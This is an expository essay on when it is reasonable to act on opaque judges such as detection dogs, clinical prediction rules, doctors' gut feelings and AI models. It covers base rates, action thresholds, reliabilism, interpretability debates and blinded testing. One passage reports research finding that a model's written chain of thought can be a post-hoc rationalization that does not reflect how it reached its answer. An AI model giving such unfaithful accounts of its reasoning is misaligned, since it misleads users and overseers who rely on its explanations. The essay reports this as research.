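# When it is reasonable to act on a system's outputs without understanding its reasoning

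## Judges whose reasoning is hidden, and the arithmetic of trusting them

An opaque judge is a person, animal, formula or machine whose outputs people act on without being able to follow how it reached them. For example, a security guard clears a mail room because a dog has sat down beside a box, and a doctor orders a scan because a patient meets one item on a printed list. Medicine, policing and the courts have long used such judges, and artificial intelligence has added one that answers questions on almost any subject.

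Someone who cannot follow a judge's reasoning can still validate the judge, which means testing its outputs against known answers or later outcomes. To validate a dog that detects explosives, a tester might hide explosives in a few of fifty boxes and record which ones the dog sits beside. Good results may persuade people to defer to the judge, that is, to act on its output in place of their own assessment rather than weigh it as one piece of evidence. A doctor defers to a list, for example, by scanning every patient on it, whatever the doctor's own view. Philosophers disagree about when a good record justifies deference.

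Opacity also depends on who is looking. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. Someone whose credit card application fails may not know why, though the bank could find out, and Müller calls this "shallow opacity". If the bank uses a neural network, its own analysts may not know either, which is the standard "black box". Müller reserves "deep opacity" for systems that no analyst could ever understand.

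### Four judges and four decisions

According to *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, 2026), airlines' cargo handlers in the United States rely on explosive detection dogs as a primary screening tool. A dog searches a row of ten parcels and sits at the seventh. Trainers call the sit a trained final response, a position (sitting, lying down, or standing and staring) that the dog has learned to take when it finds its target odour. The handler must now decide whether to set the parcel aside or empty the building.

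Dogs cannot report what they smelled, so researchers present the components of an odour separately and watch for a response. The results do not always match what the dogs were trained to find. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* reports that dogs trained to find cocaine will respond to methyl benzoate alone, a chemical that forms as one component of cocaine breaks down. *Canine Olfaction* describes an experiment with dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. 87% of them failed to signal at least one of four explosive mixtures that contained it. Their trainers wanted them to detect anything containing potassium chlorate, but most of the dogs had learned something narrower. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, offer an experienced handler's familiarity with a dog's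 posture and habits as a model for people who work with AI. That familiarity helps the handler predict what the dog will do, but it does not reveal which molecule the dog responded to.

A clinical prediction rule is a formula or checklist that turns facts about a patient into a risk or a recommendation. Suppose a man of 70 slips on ice, hits his head, and seems well two hours later. Many emergency doctors would turn to the Canadian CT Head Rule, which dates from 2001. *Awareness and use of the Canadian computed tomography head rule* lists its criteria. Five items mark high risk: a less than full score on a standard consciousness scale two hours after the injury, a suspected open or depressed skull fracture, any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull, vomiting at least twice, and being 65 or older. Two more mark medium risk: memory loss covering at least the half-hour before the blow,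 and a dangerous cause such as a fall down five stairs. The man's age alone puts him at high risk, so the doctor orders a CT scan.

Anyone can read those criteria and apply them by hand, which sets the rule apart from the other judges in this section. But a doctor can calculate a score by hand without knowing why it works. Most items in the head rule are self-explanatory, but people who build prediction models don't require that. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* states the principle that any variable that improves the prediction is useful, whatever its causal role. One example is red cell distribution width, which measures how much a patient's red blood cells vary in size. Laboratories report it with every full blood count, and high values are associated with higher death rates in heart, kidney, liver and lung disease and in cancer. *A single postoperative red cell distribution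 width measurement* describes the mechanisms behind a raised value as still incompletely understood. Adding the measure to existing severity scores still improves their predictions, and most of the studies that showed this did not investigate why, according to *Biological pathways underlying the association of red cell distribution width*.

Experts pose a different problem, because they will answer if asked. A family doctor in Flanders examines a feverish child, finds nothing alarming, and still feels that something is wrong. The doctor must choose between sending the child home, looking again, and referring the child to hospital. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) had doctors record whether they felt that something was wrong "even if the clinician was unsure why". The doctors did this for 3,890 children, at the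 end of the consultation and before any test results came back.

A doctor asked to explain a gut feeling might mention the child's drowsiness or the mother's worry, and both were associated with gut feelings in the study. But the researchers' statistical models of the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The researchers had also expected a high temperature with no obvious source to trigger the feeling, but it had no detectable influence, though they allow that parents' concern may have absorbed its effect. A doctor who says "it was the fever" could be giving a sensible reason that had little to do with the feeling.

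The last judge is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A programmer asks it whether a change to a payroll system is safe to release. The model writes a page of reasoning and concludes that it is, and the programmer has to decide whether to release the change. The written reasoning, called the model's chain of thought, may not reflect what produced the answer, even though it appears to provide the explanation that the dog and the blood score lack.

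Researchers have found, mostly by altering the question, that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. When they insert a suggested wrong answer into the prompt or reorder the options in a multiple-choice test, the model's answer sometimes changes but its reasoning doesn't mention the alteration. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) calls such reasoning "a post-hoc rationalization". Other experiments alter the reasoning itself, by inserting an error or replacing the text with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the text. *Position* (2026) describes a further test, which changes the factor the model named as decisive and checks whether the answer changes to match. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often go on generating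 reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

The written reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also notes that it tends to be faithful when the model cannot get the answer without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the comparison used only one type of hint on one benchmark. Summaries of this literature conflict even on the effect of model size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes larger models as less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes them as generally more faithful. For now, a programmer who reads the page of reasoning has uncertain evidence of how the model reached its answer. Examining the model itself is even harder. Wood and Rebera point out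 that a large model has too many internal connections for a person to inspect, and that developers may replace it before anyone could finish a review.

### Measuring a judge from the outside

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no judge performs in a test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags. The false alert rate is the share of empty or healthy cases that it wrongly flags. Medical papers usually report the complement of the false alert rate, called specificity, so a specificity of 90% is a false alert rate of 10%. Neither number means much alone, because a detection dog that alerted to every parcel would have a sensitivity of 100% but also a false alert rate of 100%.

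Even together they do not answer the question that the handler has when the dog sits, which is how likely this parcel is to contain anything. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of the judge's flags that turn out to be right. It depends on a third number that has nothing to do with the judge: the base rate, or how common true cases are among all those the judge is shown. With sensitivity s, false alert rate f and base rate b,

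positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The numerator is the number of correct flags, and the denominator is the total number of flags. Suppose a judge flags 90% of true cases and 10% of empty ones, and receives a thousand cases at a time.

| Base rate | True cases in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
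| 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | about 32% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. When true cases are rare, the false alarms (a tenth of the empty cases) far outnumber the correct ones (nine-tenths of the true cases). People who hear that a judge is "90% accurate" tend to assume the top row. A test with equal numbers of full and empty boxes will produce that row, but a cargo shed or a doctor's waiting room may be nearer the bottom one.

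The calculation is quicker in odds. Dividing sensitivity by the false alert rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is 9 for this judge. Each flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

When the Flemish doctors' gut feeling flagged a child, it was usually wrong, because serious infections were so rare. The doctors assessed 3,369 of the children as not seriously ill, and hospitals later admitted six of those with a serious infection. Gut feeling had flagged two of the six, along with 44 children who had no such infection. Its likelihood ratio was 25.5, far better than that of the imaginary judge in the table, but the base rate was about 0.2%, so only two of the 46 flags (about 4%) were right. The absence of a gut feeling lowered a child's risk only from 0.2% to 0.1%. With just six true cases, the estimated sensitivity of one in three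 is very uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 4% to 100%). A later and larger study of children with respiratory infections, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, did not find strong evidence that the feeling predicted a worse course after adjusting for other factors.

The head rule performs similarly. *Evaluation of Clinical Characteristics and CT Decision Rules in Elderly Patients* covers 2,310 older people with minor head injuries, 77 of whom had a lesion that mattered. The rule flagged 848 patients, of whom 59 (7%) had such a lesion, and missed the other 18 patients who had one. The comparison cannot have treated age alone as a trigger, or the rule would have flagged most of the group.

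Judges that give a probability, rather than a yes or no like the dog, also need to be measured on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The Wells score, a points system for suspected blood clots in the lung, shows how to check this. *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* reports that in the largest study of the score, 1.3% of patients in the low band had a clot, 16.2% in the middle band and 37.5% in the high band. Before quoting those figures to its own patients, a hospital can check whether about 16 in every hundred of its middle-band patients turn out to have a clot. Although the formula is public, it relies partly on a doctor's hidden reasoning, because it gives three points to patients whose doctor thinks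 a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis.

Good calibration doesn't prove skill. A doctor who gave each of those 3,369 children a 0.2% chance of serious infection would have been almost perfectly calibrated without identifying any child as being at higher risk than the others.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 7% or 32% is good enough depends on what happens next. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the standard way of working this out into medicine in 1975, in a paper whose influence *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. Let p be the probability that the judge is right about the case at hand, B the benefit of acting rightly and C the cost of acting wrongly. Acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger whenever

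p > C / (B + C).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited*. B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and H, the harm, is how much worse off it leaves a healthy patient. Both are measured against not treating, so a disaster that treatment averts counts towards B.

Suppose the judge in the table is a dog sniffing parcels for drugs, and 5% of the parcels contain some. About 32% of its alerts are right. If an officer X-rays each flagged parcel, and stopping a drug shipment does 19 times as much good as a needless X-ray does harm, the threshold for acting is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%. The alerts are accurate enough to meet it, and still would be if only 1% of parcels contained drugs. Now suppose the officer wants to arrest the addressee on the alert alone, and a wrongful arrest does nine times as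 much harm as a rightful one does good. The dog and its error rates are the same, but the threshold is now 9/(1 + 9), or 90%, far above 32%. Even if half of all parcels contained drugs, the alerts would only just meet it.

The weights 19 and 9 are invented, and people will argue about the weights in real cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes a similar pattern among doctors, who may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. Van den Bruel and colleagues reach a similar position on gut feeling without using the formula. With 22 false alarms for every correct one, acting on the feeling is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a serious infection is more than 22 times the harm of a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet when acting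 means a second careful examination. The researchers want a gut feeling to lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents. They warn that referring every child who gives an inexperienced doctor such a feeling could fill emergency departments for little benefit.

The judge's reasoning affects the inequality only through p. This is why acting on an opaque judge can be reasonable, and also why a wrong p does so much damage. The officer's 32% holds only if the dog performs in the shed as it did in the test and one parcel in twenty contains drugs. The X-ray's margin is wide enough to allow for a good deal of error in those assumptions, but an arrest leaves room for hardly any.

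Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the classic threshold is for a decision-maker who has no further test available. An officer with an X-ray machine doesn't have to choose between making an arrest and doing nothing on the dog's evidence. The officer can X-ray the parcel first, then decide whether to make an arrest based on what is in it.

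## Arguments over whether a good record is enough

The threshold for acting does not depend directly on a judge's reasoning. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether reliability alone can justify a belief. Lawyers also disagree about whether a justified belief is enough to act on, because a belief that a flat contains a gun may be well justified and still not be sufficient grounds for searching it.

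### Reliable without knowing it

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief gets its justification from the process that caused it. He dropped the common assumption that anyone with a justified belief can say what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) states his central principle that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman left the required share vague, though it must be well above half. Eyesight, memory and careful reasoning count as reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. The theory, called reliabilism, suits everyday cases, since someone who sees rain at the window can be justified in believing that it is raining without knowing any optics. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories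 of justification.

Hatcheries employ people to sort day-old chicks by sex, and the good ones are fast and rarely wrong. In the philosophers' version of this example, the sorter doesn't know which feature of the chick she responds to, though real sorters can describe part of what they look for. Reliabilists hold that her belief that a chick is male is still justified, which seems plausible. But she probably has a good deal of evidence that she is reliable, since a teacher corrected her until she stopped making mistakes and the hatchery still pays her. Her belief may therefore be justified partly by this evidence, and not by her reliability alone.

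In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it or that such a power could exist. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, so it is justified according to simple reliabilism, but BonJour thought it obviously was not. Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, Mr Truetemp, is closer to a machine. A surgeon has secretly implanted a tiny thermometer and computer in his head, which give him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He believes that it is 104 degrees, but he has never checked such a thought against a thermometer and doesn't wonder where it came from. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has correct information but no knowledge.

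The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reliabilist replies. One is that people judge whether a belief is justified by comparing the process that produced it with mental lists of processes with good and bad records. Clairvoyance resembles the processes on the bad list, so people deny that Norman's belief is justified even after hearing that his power works. This explains their reaction but does not show that it is correct. Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliabilism. To be justified, a belief that does not rest on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power does not seem to have developed this way.

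Neither reply is much use to a dog handler or a doctor using a neural network, because the hidden process they rely on happens outside their own heads. They need a record of how often it has been right. Suppose Norman writes down each hunch about the President and checks it against the next day's newspaper. After 200 entries, he has been right 198 times. His clairvoyance works exactly as before, but he now has the same sort of reason to believe his next hunch as he has to believe a good weather forecast. BonJour's objection depended on Norman having no evidence either way, so with this record even someone who rejects reliabilism can accept his next hunch.

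Validating an opaque judge amounts to keeping Norman's diary, so the old counterexamples are mainly objections to relying on judges that nobody has checked. But Norman must check his hunches against newspapers, not against further hunches. He also has to decide whether the 198 successes show that he is reliable about everything, about heads of state, or only about heads of state whose movements he half-remembers from the radio. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and the process may be reliable under one description but not another.

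An opaque judge's good record may not hold when conditions change. The dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, for instance, did not reliably detect it in mixtures. Someone who has only the record must test each change or guess its effect, whereas understanding how the process works would often let them tell which changes matter.

### Medicines, black boxes and simpler models

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends opaque systems on the grounds that doctors have long relied on treatments with good records that nobody could fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have given lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and still do not know quite why it works. London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes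 is often incomplete, and that plausible theories about why a treatment ought to work have often proved wrong. In such a field, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. If a hospital turns down the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it, patients are exposed to the extra errors.

The comparison helps only those systems that have a record like aspirin's. Doctors observed aspirin's effects in the patients who took it, but many diagnostic systems had no similar record when London wrote. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, noted that few of the promising results had been clinically validated, and that matching doctors on a labelled set of images differs from diagnosing patients in a working hospital. London's argument does not excuse the lack of validation, since he wants verification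 to provide the assurance that explanation cannot.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek asked in 2018 what could justify trusting a computer simulation too complex for anyone to follow. Their answer, computational reliabilism, keeps Goldman's principle and lists the evidence that could show a computer process to be reliable. Norman had no such evidence before his diary. Developers can check that the program does what its design specifies and that its results match measurements. They can also vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold. Users can look at the successes and failures of earlier systems of the same kind, and experts can judge whether the model and its results make sense.

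Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They doubt that transparency solves the problem, because a tool that explains an opaque algorithm is itself an algorithm, and users then need a reason to trust the tool. They add that a reliable system gives a doctor good reason to believe its result, but the doctor must still decide what to do about it, which depends partly on what the patient wants.

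The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees with them about explanation tools but draws the opposite conclusion, preferring models that people can read in the first place. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, points out that an explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure.

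Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a rule short enough to memorise, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. A defendant can check whether the court has the right age and number of offences for the rule, whereas a typing error among COMPAS's 130 inputs may go unnoticed. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

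The two sides disagree more sharply about a case from the 1990s. Researchers were building models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The researchers had a more accurate neural network but decided not to use it, since it might have learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see. Rudin's side sees this as showing the value of readable models, because somebody spotted the asthma rule and could remove it.

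London's position suggests a different explanation. The model was right about who had died under the care that hospitals gave at the time, but it was a mistake to use that prediction to decide who should get less care. Validation for the intended use could have exposed the error in either model. Readable rules also carry a risk, because people can mistake associations for causes. But a trial that exposed such an error by sending asthmatic patients home would put those patients in danger, so a cautious hospital would want to read the rules first.

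London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy for explanation, and Rudin's proposal applies only where no accuracy is lost. The remaining factual question is whether anyone can build a readable model that does equally well on a given task. For tables of patient or court data, the answer is often yes. Nobody has a readable substitute for a frontier model, so a hospital or software company that wants to use one must rely on the model's track record or do without it.

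### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

When a system's record is good, and better than the user's own, a user who has an opinion must still decide what to do with it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) approaches this question through an older debate about human experts. Linda Zagzebski and others hold that an authority's judgement should pre-empt, or replace, one's own reasons, so a patient who learns what the specialist thinks should stop weighing the symptoms herself. Opponents hold that she should add the specialist's judgement to her own reasons as a weighty one. Only the first view describes deference in the sense used so far.

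The case for replacing one's own judgment with a system's rests on the system's track record. If a system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 34 questions in a hundred. The system will be right on 27 of those and the doctor on 7. A doctor who always sides with the system will be right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls to 80%. Overruling the system some of the time therefore makes her less accurate unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about.

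But the doctor's opinion is still useful. When she and the system agree, they are right about 95% of the time, and when they disagree, the system is right only about 79% of the time. A doctor who discards her own view treats every answer as 90% certain. If a treatment is worth giving only when the answer is more than 85% certain, she will give it even when she would have disagreed with the system and should have looked further. A doctor who considers her own view would give the same yes-or-no answers but would differ about when to act on them.

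Lange favours adding the system's output to the user's other evidence. An authority can overlook something that the user knows, and when an opaque system usually outperforms its users, they may assume that it has already taken their information into account. Lange also argues that AI systems give fewer signs of error than human experts, who may hesitate, contradict themselves or break the norms of their field. An expert who overrules a doctor can usually give reasons to replace hers, whereas a bare output leaves her with none. Lange adds that doctors who keep weighing the evidence are less likely to lose that skill, which they will need when the system fails.

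The rule that Lange ends up with is more deferential than the label "adding" suggests. A user should defer to a system with an established advantage by default, but should withhold or reconsider if

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

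Someone who follows this will usually accept the system's output in place of her own judgement, but will occasionally reconsider the question. The last condition lets the doctor identify the disagreements in which her own view should prevail, such as when the patient has told her something that is not in the file.

Opacity makes that condition hard to apply, because it requires some idea of what information the system used. This is fairly easy for a program that reads chest X-rays, since it received the image but not the patient's own account. The first condition is manageable there too. Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the requirements for this sort of authority, and says that narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. A general-purpose model that takes questions on almost any subject has no such clear boundary, and a user may not notice when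 a question falls outside the areas where it has been tested.

### What accuracy leaves out

People subject to a decision may also want reasons for it. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a police tool called the Contraband Detector, which uses more than a hundred variables to pick out homes likely to contain illegal weapons. Of the homes it names, 80% do contain them, a rate that many detection dogs would struggle to match. When it names an apartment, the police ask a judge for a search warrant and offer only the tool's success rate as evidence. Many people feel that the judge should refuse, even though the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a warrant and 80% is certainly probable.

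Brennan-Marquez thinks they are right, because probable cause requires an inference to be plausible as well as likely. The police must be able to explain why the facts point to a crime, and the judge must be able to compare that explanation with the best innocent one. To do this, the judge needs to know the facts behind the inference, to see how they led to it, and to have enough of them to support more than one explanation. The detector supplies only an address. A drug dog supplies little more reasoning, but Brennan-Marquez sees a difference because the officer is there when the dog alerts and can take into account that the day is sweltering or that the handler may have prompted the dog.

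Judges are also there to protect more than accuracy. The detector might rely heavily on residents' religion, politics or race. Many people would object to that even if those variables did predict who had weapons, but they can't object if they don't know the detector is using them. Critics reply that all evidence is statistical, including an officer's remark that a weaving car suggests a drunk driver. Brennan-Marquez grants this but maintains that drunkenness explains the weaving, while the detector's score doesn't explain anything about the flat.

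Selbst's direct reply, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), argues that the puzzle works only because it rules out examining the machine. Real black boxes can generally be tested. Police can ask the engineers where the training data came from, or change one input at a time and see how the output changes. A tool with a hundred inputs also takes context into account, contrary to what Brennan-Marquez supposes. If being in an apartment block makes weapons less likely, the score will already reflect that.

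Selbst mainly argues that a demand for an explanation means little until someone says what question it should settle. To check for racial discrimination, testers can vary race, account for correlated variables, and measure the effect. Past results are enough to show whether a system is reliable. When police act on an anonymous tip, American courts look for signs that the tip is reliable but do not require a full account of how the informant got the information. It may be impossible to describe completely how a large model gets from input to output, and Selbst doubts that the Fourth Amendment ever requires such a description.

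This resolves much of the puzzle. A judge who learns that the detector ignores religion, and has been right in four homes out of five in the same city, knows far more than the original story allowed. But getting these answers requires access to the detector, which a company may refuse by claiming trade secrecy, and someone has to think of the right questions. The answers also describe the detector in general, so the tenant of Apartment 2L, who may be among the 20% it gets wrong, still has nothing specific to deny.

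Michael Rich had written about that gap a year earlier, in an article on programs that learn from government data to pick out likely offenders, which he called automated suspicion algorithms. Brennan-Marquez cites Rich's example of police making ten searches, five of people who are almost certainly guilty and five of people who are almost certainly not. The ten may meet the standard on average, but the five who are almost certainly innocent have a clear complaint. An 80% success rate could come from a similar mixture. If the tool's data are a month old and an officer knows that the tenant of 2L moved in yesterday, the 80% no longer applies to that flat. Rich therefore holds that officers cannot rely on an algorithm's prediction alone and have to consider whatever else they know.

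Selbst agrees, for much the same reason, that people must stay involved, but warns that an officer who adjusts the model's score for a fact it already includes counts that fact twice. The officer should instead bring in facts that the model lacks. This is Lange's fourth condition, derived here from the law of searches, and it has the same problem, because the officer has to know what went into the model.

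### Holding machines to a higher standard

Selbst also notes that police officers do not report everything that makes them suspicious. Clothing, skin colour and the time of night may all have contributed, consciously or not, to a suspicion that an officer explains to the judge with two simple facts. Jury deliberations are secret by design, and American law allows inquiry into them only for a few reasons, such as evidence that a juror relied on racial prejudice. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues generalised from observations like these, arguing that demanding to see an algorithm's inner workings applies a standard that no human decision-maker meets. They argued that people accept a human decision once they have heard ordinary reasons, based on what the person believed and wanted, and do not ask to inspect the brain.

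Bambauer (2013), in *Defending the Dog*, had already made the same complaint about how drug dogs are judged. She answers the objection that dogs are often wrong by comparing them with detectives. When American police searched for drugs on warrants based on ordinary detective work, they found them 38% to 61% of the time, and the lowest estimate she cites for dogs falls within that range. The comparison is rough, because dogs and detectives look at different groups of people, with different base rates. Officers' decisions are opaque too. For her, the important difference is who suffers from the mistakes. Human errors fall on people who look suspicious to the police, while a dog's false alerts could fall on anybody, which she calls "refreshingly democratic".

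That holds only if the dog is not taking its cue from the officer. Bambauer knows this but sets handler bias aside, arguing that evidence from the field was thin. If handlers do prompt their dogs, the errors will affect the same people as before and will look more objective. Sniffing everyone evenly also lowers the base rate, so a larger share of the alerts will be false. She responds by proposing a limit, fixed in advance, on how many additional fruitless searches a department may cause, along with public records of every sniff and alert.

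She also found signs that people's objections to an opaque judge depend on what it is looking for. In an online survey of 69 Americans, half read about dogs that sniff for drugs and half about dogs that sniff for dead bodies. Even when the dog never made a mistake, 60% of the first group thought its use violated privacy, compared with 26.5% of the second. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large, and opacity cannot explain it because both dogs were equally opaque.

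There are still reasonable grounds for asking more of machines than of people. Lange points out that even when experts don't explain themselves, other people share a framework with them and can partly reconstruct how they must have been thinking. A flaw in a program also affects every case in every city that bought it, rather than only one officer's cases. And machines can meet some standards that people cannot. A tester can run a program twice on the same driver, changing only the driver's race, and repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon. Officers can't be tested this way, because a real driver's race can't be changed and the officer would remember the first encounter, but that is a poor reason not to test programs.

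These replies support asking the same questions of people and systems (whether they are accurate here, and whether they treat similar people the same way) and accepting different evidence for the answers. None of the replies supports the idea that a human explanation is always worth having. A Flemish doctor pressed to explain a gut feeling, for example, might well have given a wrong reason.

A good record may not be enough to win public acceptance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls opacity a "legitimacy deficit", using "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief among the governed that power is exercised rightfully. Research on how people respond to police and courts suggests that they accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority explains itself and seems neutral and respectful. People who cannot tell why a system acted will see even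 a correct decision as arbitrary, and greater accuracy will not change that. Because legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe, an unfair system could also have it if it explained its decisions and seemed neutral and respectful.

Abiri suggests that where an agency cannot feasibly explain every output, it could instead publish stable principles on what its system is meant to do and will not do, send people a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences for them, and offer a route to a second look. An agency can publish principles and hear appeals without understanding the system, but giving the real reasons in a letter is harder. If nobody knows why the system refused a claim, an official or a language model can still write a plausible explanation, and the claimant may accept reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. An appeal to someone with the power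 to look at the facts afresh would do more for a claimant whose case the system got wrong.

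## Controlled tests of detection dogs

In the early 1900s, audiences in Germany watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that people who knew the answer changed their posture or expression very slightly as the taps approached the right number, and that Hans had learned to respond to those changes. According to IAABC Foundation Journal's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, Hans could not perform unless he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. Pfungst gave the signals too, and could not suppress them.

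Hans's answers were correct, so counting correct answers would not have exposed him. He failed only when nobody he could see knew the answer, which is when people need a judge. A dog that has learned to read people who know where the explosives are could do well in every training session and still be useless at an airport, where nobody knows which bag contains them. Norman's diary could have the same weakness, since 198 correct hunches prove nothing if he looked at the newspaper before writing them down.

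In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) point out a second problem with Hans, which is that onlookers interpreted what they saw according to their expectations. A test of a detection dog has to deal with both problems. The handler may prompt the dog to alert, usually without meaning to (handler cueing), and the people scoring the test may count an ambiguous movement as an alert because they know the dog is in the right place.

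### What blinding rules out

Blinding means keeping the answers from people who could affect the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both common forms in its glossary of forensic terms. In a single-blind test, the evaluator knows the outcome but the dog and handler do not (*SingleBlind Assessment/Testing*). In the stricter double-blind test, neither the assessor nor the handler may know where the target odour is, or whether there is one (*Double-Blind Assessment*).

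| Who knows where the target is | What could still inflate the score |
|---|---|
| Handler and assessor | Cues from either of them, and generous scoring |
| Assessor only (single-blind) | Cues from the assessor to the dog or the handler, and generous scoring |
| Nobody present (double-blind) | Other differences between full and empty containers |

The cues can be as small as a handler walking a little faster past an area they know to be empty, or an observer holding their breath as the dog nears the target (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020, *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*). Letting the dog off its leash removes only some of these signals. Scoring is also partly subjective, because someone has to decide whether the dog really sat. In one experiment the paper describes, observers scored the same video of animals differently depending on what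 false information they had heard about it. Observers agreed most when they were most biased, so a second assessor does not help much if both know the answer.

Some trainers dislike double-blind training. HITS K9's *The Double Blind Training Trap*, an article for police dog handlers, calls it "shared ignorance" because a handler who doesn't know whether the dog is right cannot reward or correct it at the right moment. The article does not object to double-blind testing. Lazarowski and colleagues describe a compromise in which the handler calls out the alert and a person behind a one-way mirror, or watching on a monitor, confirms it. This delays the reward slightly, but the dog can learn to accept the delay.

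Even a double-blind test can mislead if the containers with the target differ from the others in anything besides the target. Lazarowski and colleagues cite dogs that were supposed to detect low levels of an explosive but were detecting residue from the pipettes used to prepare it. *Working Dogs* describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly collapsed. Their trainers eventually found that the dogs had been partly relying on whether staff had put a dipstick in the urine samples. In a third case, dogs trained to detect cancer did worse on samples from new patients, apparently because they had memorised the old ones.

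Blinding would not have prevented any of these errors, since the information did not come from a person. Testers guard against them with fresh samples from new sources and with matched blanks, which are packaged and handled like the target samples but do not contain the target.

### What handlers expect to find

Lit and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on handler cueing in a church, which they chose because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives (UC Davis Health, 2011). They recruited 18 teams from law enforcement agencies, all certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper in two of the rooms marked where a scent was, but none of the rooms contained a target scent. One room had only the red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to interest the dogs,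 one had both, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, while an observer recorded where the handler reported alerts.

All 225 alerts in the 144 searches were therefore wrong. In the rooms with red paper, the alerts clustered around it. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, attracted more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls placed to distract the dogs.

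Although the paper marker changed where handlers reported alerts and made a search with no alerts less likely, the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms. This may be because the handlers had reason to expect a scent in all four rooms. No handler believed that a room was empty, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 225 alerts were due to expectation.

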